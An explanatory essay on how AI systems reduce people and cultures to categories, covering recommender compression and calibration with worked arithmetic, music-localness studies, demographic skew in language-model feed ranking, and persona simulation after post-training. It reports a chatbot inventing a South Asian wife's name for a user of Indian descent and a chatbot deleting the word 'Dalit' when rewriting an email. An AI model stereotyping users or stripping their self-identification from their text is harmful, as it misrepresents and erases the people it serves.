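# How AI systems reduce people and cultures to categories

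## Cultural identity, categories and what gets lost

Many AI systems act on a simplified picture of a person, such as the films they finished, their age and region, or a guess about where their surname comes from. This leaves out most of the person. Often nobody minds, but sometimes the system gives an answer that fits the category and not the person. Gautam Mukunda (2026) described a small case in Bloomberg Opinion. Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, ended up sending best wishes to his wife "Suchitra" in a reply. He knew nobody by that name, and his wife's actual name, Eva Maria, was in the fourth line of the notes Claude stores about him. Mukunda, who is of Indian descent, interpreted the error as the model inventing a wife to match his background.

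The column also ran in ThePrint as *When AI stereotypes, it doesn't guess, it defaults* (2026). In it, Mukunda identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.7, then the most advanced that Anthropic had released to the public. His best guess is that the conversation took place in a workspace with no access to the stored notes. That would explain why Claude didn't have the right name, but not why it used a South Asian one when "your wife" would have done. When he asked, Claude said it might have invented the name or mixed up contexts, and offered no record that could settle which. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but the wrong name did match his ancestry.

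Cultural identity is a person's own sense of belonging to one or more communities with shared practices, language, history or values. Mukunda's ancestry is a fact about him, but it is not his cultural identity. A woman may be Tamil at her grandmother's table, a Londoner at work and, since converting at thirty, a Quaker, without any of these identities cancelling the others. Murphy and Largacha-Martínez (2023) argue in *Avoiding Culturalism in Technological Development* that people make culture in daily interaction, so it never arrives "prepackaged". Software that treats culture as a set of objective properties ends up ascribing traits to people that "may have little to do with how they define themselves". In *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, Mwesigwa (2025) proposes that researchers start by asking "when is culture?", meaning in which situations and relationships a practice matters, instead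 of "what is culture?"

Self-definition has limits, though, because other people draw conclusions from a surname or an accent whether or not the person cares about it, and they may discriminate as a result. A system that ignored group membership altogether would miss that part of a person's life.

A recommender system picks or ranks items, such as songs or news stories, for a user, mostly from records of what that user and others chose before. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots run on language models that have had further training, called post-training, to make them follow instructions and preferred styles. The prompt is everything the model receives before it replies, including instructions and notes that the user may never see. A user profile is the stored record about one person, which can be anything from a list of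 plays and clicks to a written note about a wife's name. Personalisation means changing an output to suit a particular user. Prompts and profiles contain identity cues, such as a name, a dialect, a topic or an explicit statement, that signal group membership.

### Ten answers and one average

Suppose ten people from one town rate how much they like very spicy food on a scale of 1 to 5. Their answers are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5. A system given only the name of their town answers 3 for everyone.

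The mean of the ten answers about chillies is 3, so the system's answer of 3 for everyone matches the group's average but is right for only two people. Its average error is (2+2+1+1+0+0+1+1+2+2)/10, or 1.2 points. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is (4+4+1+1+0+0+1+1+4+4)/10 = 2 for the people's own answers and 0 for the system's, so the system's answers show none of the group's disagreement.

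If the system must give everyone the same answer, 3 is the reasonable choice because it gives the lowest average error. Answering 2 for everyone gives an average error of 1.4, and answering 1 gives 2. Any program that learns by reducing its average error, with the town as its only information, will move towards the middle answer.

Putting the variety back doesn't help much either. Suppose a second system deals the ten real answers out among the ten people at random. The mean and variance are now right, but on average the system still matches only two people, and the expected error rises from 1.2 points to 1.6. Someone who checked only the spread of answers would call this an improvement, even though a person who hates chillies may be given a 5. Both systems lack information about each individual, which no adjustment to the group picture can supply.

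### When a simplification is harmless

A cook making one pot for ten people can choose a seasoning level of 3 without wronging anyone. It becomes a problem when someone records 3 as each person's taste.

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, draws this line more carefully. The term there is "ontological flattening", where an ontology is the set of working assumptions in a system about what exists, what it can measure and what counts as evidence. Flattening in this sense turns meanings that people dispute, or that depend on place and history, into a fixed technical category that passes for neutral. Four conditions have to hold together:

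- The original concept is contested, or depends on context or history. "A safe street" qualifies; the width of the street does not.
- The system fixes the concept as a restricted category, a stand-in measure, a rule for combining answers or a benchmark target.
- Disagreement, uncertainty or abstention disappears, becomes noise, or never reaches whoever uses the result.
- The people affected have no meaningful way to contest or revise the category, before or after its use.

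On this account, compression is acceptable when its scope is limited, the reasons for it are documented, the known alternatives and dissent stay on record, and the people affected can appeal it or have it revised. The cook's pot easily meets these conditions because it serves one meal and anyone at the table can complain.

One of Mushkani's own cases shows how a project designed to preserve detail can lose it. Community organisations helped to define what makes a public space inclusive. Participants produced 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. People then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and the researchers used the results to train an image generator. Many comparisons were neutral, but the training method required a winner and a loser in each pair, so the researchers used majority voting to decide. A neutral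 answer might have meant that the image showed too little to judge, or that one street was safer and the other more welcoming. In tests, people preferred the trained model to the original more often than the reverse, so the outputs improved, but part of what people had told the project was lost.

Mushkani's three cases are companion projects about city streets and public spaces, and they illustrate the idea but do not test it. The condition about appeal also has an odd consequence: two systems could produce identical outputs, and only one would count as flattening, because the other has a working complaints procedure. That seems right for deciding how institutions should behave, but it is awkward for describing what is in an output. Here, the plain word "flattening" therefore means representing a varied group or culture as narrower or more uniform than it is, whether or not anyone can appeal.

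### Flattening, stereotyping and erasure

Travel recommendations can flatten a region into a single city. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) sent PaLM 2, a Google language model since replaced by newer ones, seven requests of the form "I like art. Which city should I visit?" They ran each request through four chatbot and tutoring set-ups and collected 280 responses. About 28% named a city in Northern Europe, and that city was always London, though the region has many other capitals.

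Stereotyping means applying a fixed picture of a group to an individual member regardless of evidence about that person, as in the example of Suchitra. Mukunda distinguishes two levels of it. A hiring tool that has only a name and guesses from it does one kind of harm. A tool that also has the applicant's degrees and work history, but still relies on the name, takes away the applicant's chance to overcome the guess. His own case doesn't fit neatly into either level, because Anthropic's product had the right name but the model may not have had access to it.

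Cultural erasure is the loss of a people's knowledge, history or practices from AI outputs, through omission or simplification. Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022) gave an early statement of the idea in *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*, borrowing from older studies of television and news, where scholars had called it "symbolic annihilation". None of the same 280 travel responses named a city in Central, Western or Eastern Africa, so the true share for those seven questions is very unlikely to be much above 1%. Part of the result comes from the wording, since asking for a single city favors the most famous one. A request for twenty might have included Dakar or Addis Ababa, though people planning a trip do ask for a single city.

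Flattening and erasure overlap. Prabhakaran and colleagues imagine an image generator that draws a mosque when a user asks for a symbol of Islam, which leaves out Islam as a political, historical, artistic and geographical term. They classify this as erasure by simplification, but it is also flattening. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) argues that absence alone is never enough to count as erasure. Anyone who alleges erasure has to specify six things, which a recent example helps to illustrate.

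The example comes from Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), a small audit of three chatbots. One test email opened with a man introducing himself as Rohan Kamble, "a Dalit researcher". Dalit is a word that people from historically oppressed castes in India use as a chosen political identity. Google's Gemini returned a polished version that kept the surname and dropped the word. In the terms of Liu and colleagues:

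| What one must specify | In the case of the email |
|---|---|
| Target: what goes missing | Kamble's identity as a Dalit |
| Object of analysis: where to look | The rewritten email |
| Base knowledge: what the output should reflect | The original email, which contains the word |
| Background conditions: the past pattern that should not recur | Caste discrimination, and the habit of dropping caste to sound neutral |
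| Alternative: an output that repeats the pattern less | A polished version that keeps the word |
| De-emphasis: how the output plays the target down | Deletion |

Dalit writers object to the convention that professional prose leaves such things out, which a defender of the chatbot's rewrite could cite in its favor. Their disagreement is therefore mainly about the background conditions. The same row of the table explains why London standing in for Northern Europe is a weak candidate for erasure. Stockholm has no history of being left out of depictions of the world comparable to the long one Qadri and colleagues can point to for African cities. The audit gives examples of the deletion but no rates. Claude kept the word in one biography and removed it from another, and xAI's Grok was more likely to keep it.

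Objectification is a more serious charge. It means treating a person as a thing, for example as interchangeable with others or as lacking a point of view that counts. Whether sorting people into categories qualifies depends on tests that philosophers have developed, and an AI system's wrong or narrow answer is not enough to show that it does.

### Where the detail goes missing

Each of these examples was found in an output, which doesn't show where the loss began. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how training shapes models, criticizes cultural benchmarks on the same grounds, because they can detect a failure without explaining where it began. Four places are worth checking.

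The cultural detail that a model leaves out may never have been in its training data. Qadri and colleagues call the indexed internet a "limited and uneven archive" of the world's cultures, and a model can't learn from material that nobody has digitised.

The model can lose detail that was in the data. A language model gives each possible continuation a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Mwesigwa blames this step for favouring common expressions over rare ones, though much of the effect depends on how the system then chooses between them. If 60% of texts use one expression and 40% use another, a model that samples in proportion will produce the less common one four times in ten, while a model that always picks the most likely option will never produce it. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026), a theoretical paper, stresses that this can happen without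 anyone intending it, and gives the example of a speaker of Darija, the everyday Arabic of Morocco, whose words come back as Modern Standard Arabic. A model can also contain associations that don't show in its answers. In *When AI Hesitates*, Lai (2026) finds that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they reply, take more steps over information that contradicts common stereotypes than over information that confirms them.

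This reduction can also happen when a system makes inferences about the user, which is probably where Suchitra came from. The system has a name, a dialect or an incomplete profile, and it fills in the rest with generalizations about the user's group.

Finally, when a language model is asked to tidy a text, its output can lose what marked the text as someone's own. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) examined 22,350 texts that language models had produced from varieties of English around the world. On average, the models removed 10.26% of cultural markers. They removed politeness formulas, honorifics and words that mark a relationship at 1.9 times the rate of vocabulary items. The meaning often survived, so a writer who checked only the meaning could easily miss the change.

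## How recommender systems compress taste

A conventional recommender system reduces each user to a short list of numbers rather than a written description. A program computes these numbers from what people play, skip and finish, and they can affect much of what people watch. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which reports experiments at Netflix, attributes 80% of nearly 97 billion hours of viewing there to recommendations.

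The process is a loop:

1. The service logs behaviour. A music service records plays and skips, the time of each, the screen the listener was on and sometimes even the scrolling. (Clicks are not the same as considered wishes.)
2. It arranges the log as a table, with a row for each user and a column for each item. A cell might hold the number of plays, or a 1 for "liked". Most cells are empty, and simple methods fill them with zeros, so "dislikes it" and "has never heard of it" look the same.
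3. Training reduces the table to a few learned dimensions. Every user and every item gets one number per dimension.
4. For each user and item, the system multiplies the two numbers on each dimension and adds up the results. The total is the predicted score.
5. It sorts the items by score and shows the user the top of the list.
6. Whatever the user does with that list goes into the log for the next round.

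The third and fourth steps together are called matrix factorisation. Current systems add a good deal to this method, such as data on the last few songs a person heard, but the basic version is enough to show how a taste can disappear.

### Five users and one dimension

Four users like global pop and drama but not regional folk. A fifth likes pop and folk but not drama. In a table with columns for pop, drama and folk, where 1 marks a like and 0 marks its absence, the first four users each have the row (1, 1, 0) and the fifth has (1, 0, 1).

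Suppose the system can keep only one dimension. Each category then gets a single weight, and the weights that give the lowest total squared error are about 0.75 for pop, 0.65 for drama and 0.10 for folk. To place the fifth user on this scale, the system adds the weights of the categories they like, pop and folk, which gives 0.75 + 0.10 = 0.85. It then multiplies 0.85 by each category's weight to get the predicted scores.

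| | Global pop | Drama | Regional folk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users 1 to 4, actual likes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Users 1 to 4, one dimension | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Fifth user, actual likes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fifth user, one dimension | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Fifth user, two dimensions | 1 | 0 | 1 |

So the system recommends drama to the fifth user, who doesn't like it, and ranks folk low. It still does well by its own measure, because its total squared error is only 14% of what it would be if it predicted zero everywhere. But about 92% of that error falls on the fifth user. With forty pop-and-drama fans instead of four, the fifth user's folk score drops below 0.01, even though their own record is unchanged.

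A second dimension repairs this completely. The table contains only two kinds of row, so two dimensions can reproduce it exactly.

A recommender can suggest something new only because compression makes it treat similar users alike. If it had enough dimensions to fit everybody, it would copy the table perfectly and predict nothing, since every song a user has never played would come back as a zero. Designers therefore use far fewer dimensions than there are tastes. One model in *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (Matrosova, Marey and colleagues, 2024) had 64 dimensions for a catalogue of more than 565,000 tracks.

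Compression tends to lose tastes for less popular artists first. Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad (2023), in *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative*, studied this in listening data from the music site Last.fm, with 1,867 users and 1,529 artists. They added dimensions one at a time, most important first, and measured the error for each artist. Halving the error took an average of 78 dimensions for the most popular tenth of artists and 455 for the least popular tenth. The error for the Brazilian singer Claudia Leitte fell below 20% of its starting value only after more than 1,000 dimensions. These figures measure how well the compressed table reproduces known plays, which isn't quite the same as how good the recommendations are. But they show that a cut-off at 64 or 100 dimensions would discard most of what the data held about some artists.

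In the same experiment, some of the early dimensions each described a single very popular artist. These dimensions took up limited space in the model without helping to predict what else the artist's fans might enjoy. Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad propose giving less popular items more weight during training, which produced better recommendations than the standard method on their data.

### How the loss feeds the next round

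Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour popular items more than users' own behaviour would justify. One cause is that a model has too few dimensions. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (2023) finds that such models overfit to existing popularity and then amplify it in future data. Training can also cause it. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (2024) finds that the usual step-by-step optimisation strengthens the dominant dimension relative to the rest, so a model may use fewer dimensions in practice than its designers gave it.

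*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) tested a recommendation model from the streaming service Deezer on Spotify playlist data and found a Gini coefficient of 0.87, where 0 means everyone gets an equal share and 1 means one party gets everything. Songs that were common in the training data took a larger share of the recommendations than of the data, and many rare songs were never recommended. This inequality did not start with algorithms, though. According to the same work, the top 1% of newly released songs get 99.99% of radio plays.

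An algorithm adds a feedback loop. Suppose the fifth user opens a home page full of drama. They watch some of it because it is there, and they play no folk that month because none appeared. If the service trains on recent data, their new row is (1, 1, 0), the same as everyone else's. One dimension now reproduces the whole table without error, so the system's measured accuracy improves.

Matrosova and colleagues cite earlier research in which only a minority of streaming users relied mainly on algorithmic recommendations to choose what they heard. Still, simulations suggest that recommendations do shift some groups away from local music. *Oh, Behave!* (2024) fed recommendations back into Last.fm listening profiles over repeated rounds. Most of the models reduced the share of music by artists from the listener's own country, and in the long run the effect was greatest for listeners from less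 represented countries, such as Finland.

### Calibration

*Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) proposed what has become a standard remedy. Steck, a researcher at Netflix, imagined a user who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. It seems reasonable to expect about 30% of this person's recommendations to be action films, but a system that maximises accuracy may well offer none.

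Consider a user who chooses romance films 70% of the time and action films 30% of the time. If a recommender system knows only this split, it is right 70% of the time when it always guesses romance, but only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time when it guesses each genre in proportion. Knowing more about individual films doesn't necessarily add action films to the user's recommendations. In a public dataset of film ratings, Steck found that the top film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth. But this user chooses romance 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as often as action, so even the tenth romance film is more likely to be played than the top action film, and a list of the ten likeliest films contains only romance.

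Steck's measure compares two sets of proportions: p(g), the share of genre g in the user's history, and q(g), its share in the recommended list. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

C(p, q) = Σ p(g) × ln[ p(g) / q̃(g) ], where q̃(g) = 0.99 × q(g) + 0.01 × p(g)

The sum runs over all genres. The second formula smooths the list's distribution by mixing in 1% of the user's history, so that a missing genre doesn't cause a division by zero. For the all-romance list, q̃ is 0.997 for romance and 0.003 for action. Its score is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.997) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.003), or about 1.13, compared with 0 for a 70/30 list.

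Most of the gain comes from the first few action films. A list with nine romance films and one action film already scores 0.15. An even split scores 0.08, so the most diverse list is not the best calibrated one. The all-romance list's score of 1.13 also depends heavily on the smoothing. It rises to about 1.82 with 0.1% smoothing instead of 1%, so scores are comparable only when they use the same setting.

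To apply the measure, the system rebuilds its existing ranked list one title at a time. At each step it adds the title that gives the highest value of (1 − λ) × total predicted score − λ × C, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much calibration counts.

The conflict between accuracy and balance comes partly from how researchers define accuracy. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) gives an example in which a user watches one film at a time and sometimes wants romance, sometimes action. If the list already includes several romance films, another adds little when the user wants romance and nothing when they want action. Under the example's assumptions, the calibrated list serves the user best.

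Calibration has limits. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), whose survey of 53 papers is also called *Calibrated Recommendations*, note that old preferences may no longer apply, and that calibration can narrow the list for someone with a single past interest. Steck anticipated the second problem and suggested mixing some unfamiliar genres into the target. A harder problem is that the method preserves only the categories somebody has already defined. If the catalogue files Tamil film songs and Malian blues together under "world music", a recommender can replace one with the other and still score a perfect 0. Steck's method allows extra terms for other attributes, including language, but someone has to think of them and label the items.

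A recommender that matches listeners' tastes on one attribute may not match them on another. In *Oh, Behave!*, the model that best matched listeners' preference for popular or obscure music was the worst at matching the countries their music came from.

### Local music on real platforms

Matrosova and colleagues tested whether recommenders push people away from local music. For each user, they calculated the local share of recommended tracks minus the local share of the user's plays, then averaged the differences over all users. For a listener whose plays are 40% local and who gets three local tracks out of ten recommendations, the difference is −0.1.

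An earlier study used this measure on Last.fm users and found that a neural-network recommender favoured foreign music, while an older method based on similarity between tracks tended to favour local music. Matrosova and colleagues repeated it with March 2019 listening data from 30,000 Deezer users, 10,000 each from France, Germany and Brazil. In the original set-up, with ten recommended tracks, both methods favoured local music on average in all three countries. Whether a method favoured local or foreign music could also change with the number of tracks recommended, or with whether the model was trained on one country's data or everyone's.

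The direction of the bias even changed with the definition of "local". In Germany, the neural network was biased against local music when the researchers labelled artists by their country of activity, and towards it when they used country of origin. About three quarters of the streams by French users had a country label, but only 36% to 41% of those by Brazilian users did. A claim that "the algorithm" erases local music needs to specify the dataset, the model and the definition of "local". The simulated drift in *Oh, Behave!* uses the same Last.fm data that proved unrepresentative here.

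*Algorithmic Discoverability and Cultural Fairness on Music Streaming Platforms* (Pastukhov, 2026) estimates how much exposure Spotify's algorithms give songs from the charts in France and Canada. The analytics company Music Tomorrow produced the estimates with an association of Québec and Canadian music publishers. French-language artists in France received about 12 times as much algorithmic exposure in their home market as French-language artists in Canada did in theirs. Some of that gap may reflect the larger French-speaking audience in France. The comparison within Canada is more telling, since local artists who sing in French got less local exposure than either local artists who sing in English or international acts. However, the figures are a vendor's modelled estimates, and the publishers' association has a stake in the results. The sample of chart songs also leaves out the obscure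 music that is most at risk.

There is also decent evidence that recommenders widen what people consume. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), researchers from Netflix and two universities built a statistical model of viewing and checked it against a randomised experiment. They estimated that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix replaced its current system with matrix factorisation, a simpler way to personalise recommendations, and by 12% if it used a popularity ranking, with less diverse viewing in both cases. Several of the researchers have a financial stake in Netflix, but the direction of the result is plausible because a popularity ranking shows everyone the same titles.

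Titles of moderate popularity benefited more than broadly appealing or very niche ones. That fits the five-user calculation, because a taste shared by a fair number of people gets its own dimension and a very rare one doesn't. A wider range of titles may still not represent more cultures.

National listening habits don't seem to be merging either. *Do Music Preferences Reflect Cultural Values?* (2025) cites research showing that countries' musical preferences are moving apart along cultural lines. *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025) reports that local artists have remained dominant in Italy while streaming has grown. Neither finding isolates the effect of recommendations, since Italians might have chosen Italian music under any system, but both are evidence against the idea that global platforms give everyone the same music. Concern about small groups inside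 large markets, such as francophone musicians in Canada, is better supported.

### The listener and the music that designers assume

More dimensions and better labels would improve a recommender's representation of a user, but it would still be the same kind of representation. The music scholar Georgina Born objects to that kind of representation. Born, Morris and colleagues (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Music Recommendation, and the Curation of Culture* that music recommenders incorporate both a theory of the listener and a theory of music.

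In this theory, the listener is a series of individual choices. She needs help managing more music than she could ever hear. Her taste develops along paths that the system infers from millions of other people, so the theory does not account for someone who turns against a genre, or who loves a song because it is ridiculous. The log records dancing, singing together and listening with family only as plays on somebody's account.

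Recommender systems also treat music as a signal. A digital recording typically contains 44,100 numbers per second, which software reduces to features such as pitch, tempo and beat. Born and colleagues object that designers took these features from global commercial pop and now apply them to all music, along with the assumption that music comes in tracks of three to five minutes. Many traditions don't fit, including some in which the performance, the place and the people present are part of the music, so that recording it already changes it drastically.

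The argument is conceptual, and parts of it claim more than the mathematics supports. A user-by-item table can represent a person who likes both death metal and lullabies if the system keeps enough dimensions. But the table can't hold the reason, such as a new baby, and the reason often determines whether a recommendation makes sense. Born and colleagues also complicate the idea that recommenders file people under fixed labels. Streaming services revise their profile of a listener with every play, and an inferred label such as ethnicity may be only a probability that changes with the next purchase.

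In *Recommender systems as cultural technologies*, Born (2022) warns critics against assuming that people become whatever the system projects. Born gives the example of the Roland TB-303, a machine launched in 1981 to play bass lines for solo guitarists, which sold poorly. A few years later, a Chicago trio called Phuture bought one cheaply, turned its knobs until it made a squelching sound, and helped to create acid house. Users brought a culture to the machine that its designers hadn't planned for. Born leaves open whether this can happen with a streaming service, which has no knobs to turn and whose workings outsiders can't see.

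### When a language model does the ranking

Some platforms now use language models for part of the ranking. These models read the items themselves, so they don't need a history of plays. X, for example, has begun to build the chatbot Grok into its recommendation system. This could help unknown authors, since a good post with no likes can still rank well because of its text, but the ranking then depends on what the model treats as a good post.

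For *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 Twitter/X posts by 1,000 people who had reported their age, gender, race, politics and other attributes in a survey. They sorted the posts by date into pools of 100 and asked a model to pick the top 10 from each. They used GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since succeeded by newer models, with six different instructions and five levels of added information.

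When the models were given only the text of the posts and a plain instruction to rank them, the share of posts about news and social issues was 27.6 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the rest. Across the different instructions, the models also tended to choose longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, and they passed over conversational ones that mentioned other users.

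Those preferences affect whose posts people see. In this sample, 48.7% of posts by authors aged 65 and over were about news and social issues, compared with 15.3% for authors aged 18 to 24. The share of posts by authors aged 65 and over was 3.5 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the rest, while the share by those aged 25 to 34 was 2.7 points lower. Political centrists' share was 4.9 points lower among the chosen posts, and the shares of both the left and the right were higher. Black authors' share was between 1.6 and 2.7 points lower with all three models, a large gap for a group that made up 8.6% of the authors.

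The models may have been responding to subject and style, or to subtler signs of who was writing. To separate the two, Pagan and colleagues controlled for topic, length, sentiment and similar features. The demographic gaps shrank by a median of about a third, and most remained statistically significant. The gap for Black authors remained significant only with Claude. The remaining gaps could come from unmeasured features of the writing, so they don't prove that the models detected anyone's race or age.

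When the instruction was to choose posts that would provoke debate, men's share of the chosen posts was 11.5 percentage points higher than their share of the rest, but the gap nearly disappeared when the instruction was to choose popular posts.

Showing the models likes, retweets and follower counts generally widened the existing gaps. Chosen posts came from accounts with an average of roughly 57,000 followers when the models saw only text, and about 116,000 when they also saw each post's likes and retweets. A few huge accounts drive up these averages (the median author in the sample had 133 followers), but the models were clearly responding to popularity gained from earlier attention.

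When the researchers then added each author's survey answers, including race, gender and age, the choices changed comparatively little. This suggests that hiding authors' identities would have left most of the inequality in place, though the finding doesn't extend to labels describing the people who receive the recommendations. The test had no personalisation or feedback over time, and its panel was older and more centrist than Twitter/X users as a whole, so the gaps may differ in size on a live feed.

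## How generative models describe groups and cultures

A recommender system learns about listeners from what they play, but a language model learns about Kenyans, blind people or Baby Boomers from text, much of it written by outsiders. Chatbots describe these groups or write in the voice of their members, and image generators produce pictures of them.

### Learning from text about people

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, adjusting it to give the actual next word a higher probability. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that this training distorts a model's portrayal of a group in two ways.

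People rarely state their race, age or disability when they write online. A blind man who reviews a toaster probably won't mention that he is blind, while a newspaper feature about blindness will use the word repeatedly. A prompt that asks for the view of "a blind person" therefore steers the model towards passages containing those words, many of them written by sighted people. Wang and colleagues call the result misportrayal.

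They also argue that training discourages a range of answers because it rewards the more likely text. This is less convincing for the first stage of training. Suppose 60 of 100 similar passages continue one way and 40 another. If the model gives the first continuation a probability of q, its average loss, which training reduces, is −[0.6 × ln(q) + 0.4 × ln(1 − q)]. This loss is 0.67 when q is 0.6 and 0.98 when q is 0.9, so training penalises a model that exaggerates the majority.

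A model can still become narrow before post-training if it has too few examples of rare views to learn from. *Entangled in Representations* (2025) cites research that links weak performance on underrepresented cultures to training data that favours dominant regions. The settings that control how a chatbot picks its words can also narrow the range of its answers. But much of the narrowing happens in post-training.

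### What post-training removes

Post-training has up to three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that pass a test, such as getting a sum right.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed these stages in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released the intermediate versions. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original diversity.

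| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons step by step) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from the worked reasoning of two other models, and the Instruct version from a broader mix, which probably explains why they lost diversity at different points. In story-writing, the wording became much more varied while the meanings converged, so someone comparing two stories by eye could easily miss the loss of diversity. The Think version lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts used to test whether a model offers a single perspective on contested topics.

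Losing some of this variety did little harm. Part of it consisted of wrong answers, and a language model acting as judge preferred the post-trained model's stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. But a question about what children owe their parents may have no wrong answers to remove.

The examples and ratings used in post-training could explain the narrowing. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues, who argue that people rating answers systematically prefer familiar text, and Hamilton and Mimno, who trace the recurring names, settings and professions in AI-written stories to preference data rather than to the original training text. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) finds that larger models' output is no less diverse than smaller models' before post-training but is less diverse after it, apparently because larger models fit the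 post-training examples more closely.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models with records of human behaviour and finds that they match it slightly less closely after post-training. The average effect for models trained to follow instructions was small (d = 0.11), but it appeared across model families and sizes.

### Models in place of people

Wang and colleagues tested their two arguments by comparing models with people. They recruited 3,200 participants for a study of 16 identities in the United States, defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. Some participants answered as themselves. Others answered as they imagined a member of another group would; a White participant, for example, might answer as a Black person. The researchers then told each model to answer as someone with a given identity and collected 100 answers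 per group.

In July and August 2023, the researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo and two open models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored and Llama-2-Chat. Newer models have since succeeded all four. One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Others called for political opinions or for judgements about whether a message was toxic.

The researchers checked whether each set of a model's answers was closer to the members' own words or to the outsiders' imitation. They used six measures, including overlap in wording, distance in meaning and ratings on a five-point scale. With four models, that makes 24 comparisons for the question about daily life and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows in how many of these the model's answers were significantly closer to the imitation.

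| Identity in the prompt | Daily life, out of 24 | Politics, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

The answers about politics for women and for Generation Z were also closer to the imitation in just over half of the comparisons. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border, which sounds like a sighted person's idea of how a blind person forms an opinion.

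The result for White people is surprising, but it fits the argument about authorship. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans seldom remark on their own race, so text that mentions someone's whiteness often comes from other people. The counts need careful interpretation because the six measures use the same answers and so aren't independent, and because a count doesn't show the size of a difference. The researchers found no misportrayal in the toxicity judgements or a similar rewriting task, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

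The evidence for flattening is more consistent. Nearly every model gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every group and on nearly all four measures of diversity. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. When asked to speak as a non-binary person, the models often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored. Non-binary participants disagreed about pronouns, and one used both "he" and "they".

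For one of the four measures, participants placed their own answers on the five-point scale, while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers, so some of the gap could come from this difference in method. The other three measures come directly from the text and show a gap in the same direction.

Raising a model's temperature setting adds randomness by making unlikely words more common in its output. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4's answers still varied less in meaning than people's, even though it had begun to produce nonsense.

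Replacing labels such as "Black man" with names such as "Darnell Pierre" helped more. The researchers reasoned that names often appear beside what a person has written. With names, answers for Black men and Black women often moved closer to what members of those groups wrote themselves, though there were exceptions, such as Black men on Llama-2. Names helped less for White people. The method depends on the model guessing a person's race from a name, and a guess of that kind is probably why Mukunda was given a wife called Suchitra.

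Later work has confirmed parts of this on newer models. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families on 15 combinations of race and gender. Names again produced fewer stereotyped self-descriptions than labels did, and presenting the identity as an interview also reduced stereotyping. But some surnames common among Black Americans led models to describe people living in France. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the self-descriptions and profiles for Hispanic personas were in other languages, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups.

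In the same tests, OLMo-2-7B did better than Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times its size. The larger model was good at identifying a group's majority opinion, but in 88% of cases it gave a single answer a probability above 99.9%. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) likewise finds that models consistently overestimate how common the main opinion is within a subgroup. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested eight models and found that different personas led to similar responses in all of them. The two methods it examined for training models to play personas made the problem worse.

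### Too alike within groups, too different between them

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) seems to contradict this. It compares models' answers with responses to the General Social Survey in the United States and the international World Values Survey, and concludes that models stereotype groups instead of flattening them. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% among simulated Americans. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for real Americans and as much as 67% for simulated ones.

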